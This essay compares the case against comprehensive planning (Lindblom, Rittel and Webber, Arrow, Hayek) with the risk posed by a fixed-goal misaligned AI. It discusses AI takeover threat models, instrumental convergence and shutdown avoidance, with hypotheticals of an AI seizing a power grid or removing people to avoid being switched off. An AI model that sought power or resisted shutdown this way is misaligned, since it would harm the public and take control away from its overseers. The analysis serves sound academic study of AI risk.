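# Why contested values limit benevolent planners but perhaps not an AI pursuing its own fixed goal

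## The case against comprehensive planning and the question it raises about AI

In comprehensive planning, a policymaker ranks everything a society values, then compares all the available policies and chooses the one that scores best. Critics since the 1950s have argued that governments cannot work like this. One of their main reasons is that people disagree about what is good, so no planner can show that one plan is best for everybody. This objection applies to a benevolent planner, meaning a person or body that tries to choose the best course for a whole society and answers to the people affected. It is much less clear that it applies to an agent that pursues one goal of its own and answers to nobody. Some researchers fear that a future AI system could be such an agent and could take control away from people. If disagreement about values is a large part of why planning fails, that part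 of the case against planning may give no reason to expect such a system to fail too.

When a city decides where to run a freeway, commuters want the shortest route, the households on that route want it somewhere else, and some residents would rather spend the money on buses. Engineers can tell the council what each route costs and how many minutes it saves, but not how many saved minutes make up for a demolished street, because the residents disagree about that and no measurement would settle it. Now suppose an AI system is trying to get control of a country's power grid to help it reach a goal of its own. It may lack the skill or misjudge how people will react, and people may stop it. But it doesn't need a plan that people with competing priorities could all accept, because the better plan for that system is the one that makes its goal more likely.

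### Root and branch

Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959) is the classic statement of the case against comprehensive planning. It begins with an administrator who has to set a policy on inflation. Under the comprehensive method, the administrator would first list the relevant values in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, protection of small savings, and prevention of a stock market crash. Ranking them would not be enough, since most policies give up some of one value to get more of another. The administrator would also have to find out what members of society care about and work out how much of each value equals how much of every other. The administrator would then list all possible policies, from strict central control with no prices or markets to a free market with no public controls. Finally, the administrator would compare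 them all, using whatever economic theory helps, and pick the policy that attains the most value.

Lindblom called this the root method because it goes back to fundamentals each time. The branch method starts from existing policy. Using it, the same administrator takes one fairly simple aim, keeping prices level, and lets only a few other goals, such as full employment, complicate it. The administrator ignores most other social values and does not try to rank the few that remain.

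*Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) describes a decision-maker who considers only policies that differ slightly from existing ones, studies only those differences, and treats each choice as one in a series. The decision-maker weighs values while choosing between policies. Lindblom observed that many policy analysts find it extremely hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they compare specific policies that offer a little more of one and a little less of the other. Their choice then shows what they were willing to trade.

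The two methods also judge policies differently. Under the root method, an analyst has to show that a policy is the most appropriate means to the desired ends. Under the branch method, it is typically enough that various analysts agree on the policy, according to a table in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a course page on the 1959 article. They need not agree on the policy's purpose. In an example from Lindblom's later paper, people can support the same sales tax for quite different reasons.

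Lindblom used the example of a highway programme to argue that leaving out most of what matters is less reckless than it sounds. Suppose a president and some advisers agree on a much larger highway programme to help national defence, reduce congestion and promote economic development. They ignore road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, the destruction of homes and much else. When the programme reaches Congress, representatives of the toll-road authorities raise some of the concerns the advisers ignored, and the programme changes. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to counter it, perhaps without ever connecting the trend to the highway programme. Somebody attends to each value at some point, though no single person weighs them all. Incrementalism, the view that governments do and should make policy by comparing a few small changes,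 acting, and correcting, thus depends on many people with different concerns being free to press them.

### Wicked problems and three barriers

The freeway is a stock example in this literature. Rittel and Webber (1973) used it in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* to illustrate what they called a wicked problem, a social problem with no definitive formulation and no agreed test of success. Horst Rittel taught the science of design and Melvin Webber taught city planning, both at Berkeley, and they wrote when the American public had turned against its highway engineers and urban renewal agencies. They contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where the task is clear and so is whether it has been solved. They listed ten distinguishing properties of wicked problems, some concerning values and others the many interacting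 causes in a large society. They also doubted that handing the decision to experts would help, because an expert who picks a route is promoting a private vision of goodness over other people's, as everyone else in the argument is.

Rittel and Webber named three barriers to a perfected planning system. Theory is too weak for decent forecasting, human intelligence is insufficient for the task, and people with different politics hold different objectives, so a planner cannot pursue a single aim. Only the third is a value-based limit, meaning one that exists only because values are plural or disputed. A dictator with one clear aim would still forecast badly and might still not be clever enough. Their list ends with "and so on", so they did not present it as complete. It omits, for instance, opponents who can wreck a plan even when its aim is clear and its forecasts are good.

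An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, some constraints, and a measure of performance that scores each solution. Rittel and Webber held that defining the set and constructing the measure is the wicked part of the work, and very likely more essential than searching for the highest-scoring solution. An AI that comes with a goal already has its measure of performance, though it may still have to work out what its options are.

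### Misaligned AI, takeover and two theses about goals

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those its developers or users intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that some authors define misalignment by an AI's goals and others by its behaviour, and that misalignment can be trivial under any of these definitions. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

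AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back, is far more serious. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a leading argument, in six steps, that misalignment could lead to takeover. First, by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as military strategy or persuasion. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage. Fifth, this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith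 at first put the chance of all six steps coming true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason given for expecting a highly intelligent system to have goals that people find strange or repugnant. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal (Bostrom 2012). In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could have that skill to a superhuman degree and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals real AI systems will have, although Bostrom adds that a simple goal of this sort would probably be easier to build in than human values.

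Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is supposed to explain why an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand might be harmful. It builds on *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", in the sense that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's thesis holds that some instrumental goals, which an agent seeks as a means to a further goal, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

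Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It can calculate more of them with more computers, and none once somebody switches it off. So it has a reason to acquire hardware and avoid shutdown, though only as means to its goal. If people might switch it off, or are using matter and energy that it could turn into computers, it also has a reason to get them out of the way. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on gathering resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything it valued.

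### The argument in four steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument:

1. Because values conflict, planning for the public good is ill-posed: it has no determinate best answer, since nobody can supply a ranking of outcomes for the planner to use.
2. Much of the case for incrementalism, and against comprehensive planning, rests on this.
3. A fixed-goal agent, whose one unchanging objective ranks every outcome it can bring about, does not face the problem.
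4. So that much of the case against comprehensive planning gives no comfort about takeover by a misaligned AI of this kind.

"Ill-posed" is a stronger word than "hard". A chess problem can have a right answer even if no living player can find it, but "which route is best for the city?" may have none until someone decides how to weigh homes against travel time. Step 4 is only the claim that one familiar reason for expecting grand plans to fail would not apply to a fixed-goal agent. It doesn't imply that such an agent would succeed or that anyone will build one. Steps 1 and 2 draw on Lindblom and on Rittel and Webber, and step 3 draws on Omohundro and Bostrom. None of them combines the four steps, so the whole argument should not be attributed to any of them.

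*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) challenges premise 1. It argues that many problems that look wicked stop being so once someone states them precisely and realistically, though it concedes that problems that directly invoke human values are better candidates for the label. Lindblom held that officials and voters do not agree on objectives, but also that they can often agree on policies anyway, which suggests that a society may not need a ranking of outcomes to act sensibly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) defends a stronger claim than premise 1, that some basic human values have no common measure and so no complete ranking of them exists. It argues that an AI meant to serve human values must eventually pick one action, and that to do so it must weigh goods that cannot be weighed, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask people every time. If that is right, anyone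 trying to build a benevolent AI faces the planner's difficulty, while a misaligned AI would not.

The weak point in premise 2 is the word "much". Lindblom traced the failure of comprehensive methods to two sources, the complexity of government decisions and the special difficulties of values, and only the second supports the argument. *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, a later assessment of his 1959 essay, also identifies two foundations for his critique, the cognitive limits of individuals and conflict between preferences, and concludes that the evidence for both has grown stronger since. A reader who thinks cognitive limits explain most of the failure will find premise 2 exaggerated. Rittel and Webber were not incrementalists. They warned that small steps can make things worse. For example, an office that computerises a process saves money but may later find that the new system has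 made it harder to reorganise. So someone can accept all they say about contested values without concluding that governments should muddle through.

Premise 3 is the most criticised, although most of its critics could accept it as worded. They doubt that real AI systems would be fixed-goal agents at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the view that an intelligent agent is a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal. It argues that evolution gave humans many partly inconsistent values, and that AI systems trained on human texts absorb a similar variety, which no single utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) could capture. Thorstad similarly notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful for an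 agent's goals therefore does not show that the agent will pursue it, still less to the point of disempowering humanity. However, defenders of the risk argument need not all insist on a single goal. Carlsmith, for example, says he tries to avoid relying on models of AI systems as maximisers of a utility function.

Step 4 depends on how strongly a fixed goal would push an agent towards takeover. Bostrom himself warned that the reasons for gathering resources become complicated, in ways nobody fully understands, when an agent may face rivals of similar power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that getting from instrumental convergence to dangerous resistance to shutdown requires substantial extra assumptions. The claim that agents with a given final goal will tend to avoid shutdown does not by itself establish that agents with whole sets of goals will do so in just those situations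 where their actions would lead to catastrophe. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate view. Tarsney proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give unless one already knows what the agent wants, so the fact that power is useful may predict little. But Tarsney argues that it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an agent that would attempt a takeover is of that kind.

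## How disagreement about values leaves a planning problem without a right answer

The argument's first premise is that planning for the public good is ill-posed because values conflict. A well-posed choice requires a set of options, the facts about what each option would lead to, and a ranking of the outcomes. The ranking has to be connected, meaning that for any two outcomes x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both (a tie). It also has to be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. With a finite list of options and such a ranking, at least one option is at least as good as every other. That option is the right answer, though it may be tied with others.

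A choice is ill-posed when no option is the right answer even given all the facts. This can happen when nobody has ranked the options, when people have offered several rankings and nothing settles which one counts, or when the only ranking available is circular or incomplete.

A choice is ill-posed, rather than just hard, if even a planner with unlimited computing power who knew every relevant fact, including what everybody wants, couldn't say which option is best. When choosing a freeway route, this planner would know how much time each route saves, which families would have to move, and how they would feel about it twenty years later, but might still be unable to say which route is best for the city. Most real planning problems are also hard, so it is easy to blame one difficulty for trouble the other causes.

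Rittel and Webber added that many people are equally entitled to judge a new freeway, and that none has the power to set rules for deciding which judgment is correct.

### Three groups and three freeway plans

Suppose the city has narrowed its choice to three plans. Direct runs the freeway straight through an old neighbourhood. Outer takes it round the city across farmland. Spur stops it at the city limits and spends the savings on buses. Three groups of equal size rank the plans like this:

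| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Direct | Outer | Spur |
| Households on the direct route | Outer | Spur | Direct |
| Bus supporters | Spur | Direct | Outer |

(The bus supporters put Outer last because they expect it to spread suburbs over land that buses could never serve cheaply.)

If the residents vote on the plans two at a time, Direct beats Outer with the votes of commuters and bus supporters, and Outer beats Spur with the votes of commuters and households. Yet Spur beats Direct, because households and bus supporters prefer it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. Each group can rank the plans consistently and pick a best one, but the majority can't. Whichever plan the council builds, two thirds of the residents would have preferred the same alternative.

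If the council votes in rounds, the order decides the result. If the first vote is Direct against Outer, Direct wins and then loses to Spur. If it is Outer against Spur, Outer wins and then loses to Direct. If it is Spur against Direct, Spur wins and then loses to Outer. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the plans. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), thought the US Congress had recently shown the problem in a pure form when it had to choose among no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

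### What Arrow proved

The council might look for a better voting rule. Arrow, an economist, asked whether any rule could take everybody's individual rankings and turn them into one ranking for society. In the form that is now standard, his theorem has five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule has to work whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering.** It has to produce a ranking every time, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
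- **Weak Pareto.** If everybody prefers one option to another, the social ranking has to agree.
- **Nondictatorship.** There can be no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** When the rule ranks two options against each other, the only preferences it may use are those between these two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails on social ordering, as the freeway votes show. The Borda count, another popular method, gives points for each place on a voter's list, and it fails on independence. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with four points for first place and one for last. One voter's list is Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan, and the other two both write Bob, Ann, Cat, Dan. Bob wins by 11 points to 10. If the voter who likes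 Ann best moves Bob to the bottom, Bob drops to 9 points and Ann wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether Ann or Bob is better. In the freeway case the Borda count produces a tie, since every plan comes first, second and third once.

The core of Arrow's 1950 proof, which deals with a society of two people, applies to the freeway case if we leave out the bus supporters and count each remaining group as one person. Commuters prefer Direct to Outer, and households prefer Outer to Direct. Suppose the rule follows the commuters and puts Direct above Outer. Both groups prefer Outer to Spur, so the rule has to put Outer above Spur and, by transitivity, Direct above Spur. Yet only the commuters prefer Direct to Spur. By independence, the rule must then put Direct above Spur whenever the commuters prefer Direct and the households prefer Spur. Arrow repeated this step with other rankings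 to show that the group the rule followed would get its way on every pair, which would make it a dictator. The same would happen if the rule followed the households. To avoid a dictator, the rule has to declare a tie whenever the two groups disagree. But then Direct ties with both Outer and Spur, so Outer has to tie with Spur even though everybody prefers Outer, which means no rule meets all the conditions.

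Arrow pointed out that the voting paradox need not occur, so some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, go too far when they conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that would work for every possible set of preferences. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked". This means that the options lie along a line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. With three plans and no ties in anybody's ranking, this is possible only if there is one plan that nobody puts last. In the freeway example, every plan is somebody's worst. If discussion persuaded the bus supporters that Outer was better than Direct, the cycle would disappear and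 Outer would beat both of its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow cites some evidence that deliberation sometimes changes people's preferences in this way.

A more serious objection is that Arrow allowed his rules too little information. They use only the order in which people rank the options, and take no account of how much anybody cares. Arrow did this on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not by itself remove the impossibility. It also has to be possible to compare strengths between people. Suppose it is, and that these numbers measure each group's welfare on a common scale:

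| Plan | Commuters | Households | Bus supporters | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Outer | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Spur | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 4 |

The groups rank the plans as before, but the cycle is gone. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, ranks Direct first. Someone who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible, in the spirit of John Rawls's difference principle, ranks Spur first. Comparing welfare between people therefore lets a planner avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. But the planner still has to choose between maximizing total welfare and protecting the worst off, and people disagree about that too.

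Another way out, which interested Arrow late in life, is to ask people to grade the options, say from "excellent" to "terrible". Ranking the options by their median grade meets versions of all five conditions, at least with an odd number of people. This approach depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies.

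Arrow called his conditions value judgments that people could question, so his theorem supports the first premise in a limited but useful way. It shows that a planner who knows only how people rank the options, and who wants to meet those conditions, has no method that is sure to produce a ranking for society.

### Conflict within one person's values

A choice can have no right answer even for somebody deciding alone. Following Isaiah Berlin, *The Specification Trap* claims that some basic values have no common measure, and gives liberty, equality and mercy as examples. On this view, there are no correct weights for trading them off against each other. This claim goes further than value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values which cannot all be reduced to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that two things may have different kinds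 of value and still be comparable.

In that entry, two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. The usual argument that options can be related this way is what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose neither was, and imagine a Mozart+ who was slightly more creative than the real Mozart. According to *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post on the argument, Mozart+ is better than Mozart but still not better than Michelangelo. That would be impossible if Mozart and Michelangelo were equal.

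The same thing can happen to a planner. Take a councillor who will decide on the freeway alone and cares about both the commuters' time and the old neighbourhood. Direct saves twelve minutes a trip and destroys the neighbourhood. Outer saves five minutes and spares it. After much thought the councillor judges that neither plan is better. Then the engineers find a way for Direct to save another half a minute. The argument runs:

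1. Direct is neither better nor worse than Outer.
2. Improved Direct is better than Direct.
3. Improved Direct is not better than Outer, because half a minute doesn't settle a question like this.
4. If Direct and Outer were equally good, anything better than Direct would also be better than Outer.
5. So Direct and Outer are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

In a real tie, by contrast, a small improvement to one option is enough to make it better. If two envelopes each contain ten pounds, adding a penny to one makes it the better envelope.

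Joseph Raz used a choice of career in the same way. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better, yet slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Raz also thought that refusing to compare is sometimes part of valuing a thing properly. People are usually indignant if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explained this by saying that people who would put companionship and money on one scale are not capable of that kind of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang has objected that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. If Raz is right, a household that won't name a price for its home need not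 be bargaining, and a cost-benefit analysis that assigns a price anyway has left something out.

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. Some think that one plan is better, or that the two are tied, and the councillor just can't tell. In that case the choice is hard but not ill-posed. Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that Direct is better than Outer. Others think the plans can't be compared at all. Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, so if one small step can't make comparable artists incomparable, he is comparable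 with Michelangelo too. Several philosophers have rejected this argument.

If the trouble is vagueness, incomparability or parity, no plan is determinately best, but the councillor may still have good reason to build one of them. Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as all the others from choosing one that isn't worse than any of them. If the second, weaker standard is enough, the councillor may build either Direct or Outer. Chang is stricter, because she thinks a justified choice needs comparable options. Plans that are merely on a par meet that requirement.

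### Hayek's missing ethical code

The council has only one road to plan, but a government that wants to direct a whole economy faces an enormous number of value questions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a single economic plan presupposes a "complete ethical code", meaning a ranking of values complete enough to decide between all the courses open to the planner, in which every need of every person has a place. No such code exists, and phrases like "the general welfare" are no substitute because they are too vague to pick out any particular course of action.

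Hayek thought that people who favoured planning tended to overlook disagreements about values because each of them had a particular plan in mind. A lover of the countryside wants to keep its traditional look, a health enthusiast wants to clear away picturesque but insanitary cottages, and a motorist wants big new roads. Each sees that only planning could give them everything they want, so they all support planning until somebody has to write the plan. Hayek compared them to people who commit to a journey together before agreeing where to go.

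Hayek expected people to have no view on many of the questions a planner would have to answer. In a free society they had never needed to decide, say, how many pairs of shoes are worth one hospital bed, so they had formed no common opinion. (The shoes are not his example.) This makes the problem worse than in the freeway case, where each group at least had a complete ranking. A parliament might also fail to find a majority for any particular plan, even if every member preferred some plan to none. This would happen, for instance, if three equal parties each had a plan and each preferred no plan to either of the others. Hayek thought voting clause by clause wouldn't help, because the parts of an economic plan have to fit together.

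Hayek also made a separate claim, that no mind could take in the endless variety of people's needs and attach a definite weight to each. If that were the only obstacle, the ethical code would be too long for a human being to write or use, but a much more capable planner might manage it. Greater capability would not help where people have no agreed view of what belongs in the code. Only the part of Hayek's argument about this lack of agreement supports the claim that planning is ill-posed.

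Nearly thirty years later, Rittel and Webber reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that social scientists had been unable to find a social-welfare function, meaning a formula that would show which decisions lead to the best state of society, and had no theory of what that state would be. In practice, people had assumed that individual choices add up to the public good, but air pollution had shown that they don't always. The search for a function had failed so far, which is weaker than a proof that none exists. Rittel and Webber's doubt also applied only to measures of a diverse society's welfare that were claimed to be objective and non-partisan, and not to partisan measures, which are easy to come by.

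### How much of planning is ill-posed?

People agree about many things. Rittel and Webber credited earlier generations of professionals with paved streets, sewers, clean water in almost every building and the near disappearance of the most dreaded diseases. They thought this had been possible partly because people roughly agreed on what needed doing. Hayek accepted that citizens are practically unanimous about some functions of the state, and that a majority can form when there are few alternatives. He thought people agree most easily on things that each of them can use for their own purposes, which is close to Lindblom's point that people can support one policy for different reasons. But Hayek also thought agreement becomes less likely the more a plan covers. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for a plan that covers a whole economy than for a plan to build a sewer.

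Agreement about values can also break down. Rittel and Webber recalled that almost everybody in America had recently favoured full employment, high productivity and more consumer goods. Then people began to notice that the raw materials going into factories came out as pollution in the air and rivers, and they started to argue about whether output should keep growing.

A planner can rule out bad plans without a complete ranking. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth route that would destroy the same homes as Direct and cost the same, but save less time. All three groups can reject it. Discarding every such option leaves what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on for one person, or by one standard, without making things worse for another. Disagreement about values doesn't prevent this narrowing, but Direct, Outer and Spur all remain on the frontier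 because each is some group's favourite. As *The Specification Trap* observes, whoever has to act must still pick one.

Arrow made a related point about taxes. Under the usual assumptions, a government could abolish a tax on one commodity, redistribute some income, and leave everybody better off. But many different redistributions would achieve this, and they favor different people, so the government has to choose among them before it can act. Arrow also saw no reason for a society to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless it regards the status quo as sacred.

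Partial rankings can also lead a planner to a bad result over a series of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurability discusses a person who keeps switching careers, and the same problem can arise with roads. Suppose the councillor begins with Direct and is willing to switch to any plan that isn't worse than the current one. A slightly worse version of Outer isn't worse than Direct, so the councillor accepts it. A slightly worse version of Direct isn't worse than that, so the councillor accepts it too. The city now has a plan that the councillor would have rejected at the beginning. One remedy is to stick with a choice once it is made. The philosopher John Broome thinks that people may change their minds, but only if they disown the earlier decision. A planner who follows this rule can avoid switching back and forth, even though neither Direct nor Outer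 was ever best.

Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, counted more than 15,000 citations of Rittel and Webber's article on "wicked" problems. Pesch and Vermaas found a strong tendency among later writers to treat "wicked" as another word for "complex". They think the article's famous list of ten properties matters less than three dilemmas at its end, which none of the later papers they had read explicitly mentioned. The dilemmas are that no theory of the social good is acceptable to everybody, that better planning methods cannot remove wickedness, and that demands for equity conflict with the variety of groups making them.

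Complexity makes a problem hard, but a planner with better models and more computing power can reduce that difficulty. If a writer calls traffic congestion wicked only because it has many interacting causes, that isn't evidence that the problem is ill-posed. *Ten Hard Problems* objects that many supposedly wicked problems stop looking wicked once somebody states them precisely. This objection is strongest in such cases and weaker against the freeway cycle, which is already stated precisely.

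### A convinced utilitarian and a dictator

The argument so far is only that people share no ranking and that nobody could fairly derive one from what they want. But people also disagree about questions that do have right answers, so a right ranking could still exist. Arrow noted that an older philosophical tradition took the social good to be objective and independent of anybody's desires, and that some people had used this idea to justify rule by an elite. Pesch and Vermaas list belief in such a good among the starting points from which people still think about government. If such a good exists, the first premise is false as it stands. Planning would still be hard, perhaps extremely hard, but an all-knowing planner would know the right answer.

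Now consider a planner who is convinced that utilitarianism is true and can measure everybody's welfare. With the scores in the table above, this planner ranks Direct first, Spur second and Outer third. If utilitarianism is true, the planner has found the right answer. If it is false, the planner has made a mistake about ethics but has a complete ranking all the same. In either case the planner can choose a route and send in the builders. (Not every utilitarian would find it so simple. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and a planner who agreed might find some of them impossible to compare.)

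The planner may be unable to justify the choice to the households on the route. They can accept every number in the table and still deny that other people's shorter journeys make up for the loss of their homes. The planner can repeat that the total is higher, but to the households, the idea that the total should decide the matter is only a utilitarian's opinion.

A planner can face two kinds of limit. A limit on justified choice means that the planner cannot show the people affected, on grounds they have reason to accept, that the plan is best. A limit on effective action means that the planner cannot achieve the plan's aim. Disagreement about values directly creates the first limit, but it affects action mainly when the planner depends on other people's agreement. A parliament, for example, has to pass a plan by majority vote, and Hayek blamed the ineffectiveness of parliaments in running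 economies on the demand that they produce agreement where there was none. Residents who reject the utilitarian's reasons for a road may also go to court or block the bulldozers, and their opposition can stop the road even if the planner's theory of ethics is correct.

A real dictator gives the orders and needs no rule for combining other people's rankings. Arrow wrote that in an ideal dictatorship only one will is involved in the choice, so the method is definite in a way that voting is not. His theorem uses "dictator" in a more technical sense, to mean anybody whose strict preferences always match society's. If the range of possible preferences is narrow enough, that person may have no power at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow imagines a committee of three on which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest. Zelig is on the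 winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as the dictator even though he only copies other people's preferences.

Hayek thought disagreement about values would lead people to hand planning to experts, who would impose their own preferences, and eventually to a dictator, because dictatorship is the most effective instrument for enforcing ideals. He did not conclude that disagreement makes a single plan impossible to carry out. He even granted that almost any technical ideal could be achieved fairly quickly if it became humanity's sole aim, and that a general in wartime, unlike an economic planner, has a single end. His other reasons for expecting central planning to fail, including his argument that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, apply whether or not anybody disagrees about values.

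A dictator who wants both a grand capital and a contented army can face the same difficulty as the councillor, because there may be no truth about which of two plans is better. Silencing everyone else removes the disagreement between people, but not the conflict between the dictator's own aims. The dictator can settle that conflict by whim or by tossing a coin, without explaining the result to anyone, whereas a benevolent planner answers to the people affected and has to explain the choice to them.

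## Which parts of the case against planning depend on contested values

The argument's second premise is that much of the case for incrementalism, and against comprehensive planning, rests on conflict between values. We can find out how much by asking whether each difficulty the critics described would remain if the planner had a fixed goal. Those that would disappear depend on contested values, while the rest must have another source, such as the planner's ignorance or other people's resistance.

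In the freeway example, the planner might instead care only about minimizing the total time the city's residents spend travelling over the next fifty years. This goal ranks every outcome, though few people would support that ranking, since the total would also fall if half the residents moved away. Everything else stays the same, so the planner is no cleverer and knows no more about traffic than before, and the households on the direct route still want to keep their homes. Their wishes no longer affect which plan is best by the planner's goal, but they can still affect whether anybody builds it.

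Lindblom wrote in his 1959 article (part of which a blog reposted in 2012 as *Relations between Means and Ends (2b)*) that policymakers can settle their ends first and choose the means afterwards only so far as values are agreed, reconcilable and "stable at the margin". Values are stable at the margin, roughly, when people do not keep changing how much of one value they would give up for a little more of another. The minute-counting planner meets all three conditions, because its goal needs nobody else's agreement, involves only one quantity and never changes. These conditions are necessary for using the method, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a good plan. Rittel and Webber thought it had become less clear where and how to intervene in society "even if we do happen to know what aims we seek".

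### The ten properties of wicked problems

Rittel and Webber gave reasons for each of their ten properties, so it is possible to check which of the reasons depend on values.

| Property of a wicked problem | With a fixed goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It has no definitive formulation | Partly goes | The planner knows what counts as an improvement, but still has to find the causes of the trouble and think of remedies |
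| 2. It has no stopping rule | Mostly stays | Further study might always turn up a better plan |
| 3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Goes | "Better" now means better for this goal, so one plan either is better than another or isn't |
| 4. There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution | Stays | Consequences keep arriving for decades, whatever the planner wants |
| 5. Every attempt counts, because nobody can undo it | Mostly stays | A freeway is still there if it fails, though a planner who doesn't care about people loses one reason not to experiment on them |
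| 6. There is no complete list of possible solutions | Stays | The best plan may be one that nobody has thought of |
| 7. Every problem is essentially unique | Stays | A plan that worked in one city may fail in another because of a difference nobody noticed |
| 8. Every problem is a symptom of another problem | Partly goes | The goal settles what matters in the end, but not which cause to attack |
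| 9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy | Partly goes | The planner has less reason to prefer a convenient explanation, but still can't run a decisive experiment |
| 10. The planner has no right to be wrong | Goes as a duty | A planner who answers to nobody has no such duty, but other people may still punish or stop a planner who fails |

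The third property is the clearest case. The planner who counts minutes may be wrong that Direct saves more travel time than Outer, but whether it does is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on who is entitled to judge.

Fixing the goal hardly makes a plan easier to test. Rittel and Webber pointed out that a plan's later repercussions can outweigh its benefits. A new freeway might save time for ten years and then lose it all as people move to distant suburbs. The planner's goal covers fifty years, so adding up the minutes at the end would be an ultimate test of a sort, but the result would come too late to help choose the route.

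Irreversibility limits a planner partly because the planner cares about the people affected. One of Rittel and Webber's examples was an experimental school curriculum, whose effects last into the pupils' adult lives. That gives a benevolent planner a reason not to try curricula that might be bad. A planner who cared only about finding the most effective curriculum, and not about the children in the trials, could test twenty of them in twenty schools. A fixed goal may therefore allow some experiments that a benevolent planner would refuse to run, but it doesn't make a freeway any easier to remove.

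A fixed goal can also give a planner more options to search through, because it removes the argument about which ones are permissible. To show that nobody has listed the permissible ways of dealing with street crime, Rittel and Webber listed as options disarming the police, repealing the laws that define the crimes, giving would-be thieves free loot, and shooting all criminals. Most people would refuse even to discuss the last, but a planner whose only goal was to reduce the number of crimes would have to consider it.

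As for uniqueness, Rittel and Webber warned that a city building a subway should not just copy San Francisco's, because differences in commuters' habits or housing patterns might outweigh any similarities between the two systems. Some differences between cities are in what people value, but for the minute-counting planner these are more facts to find out, like the type of rock under the streets.

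### Properties that mix values with causes

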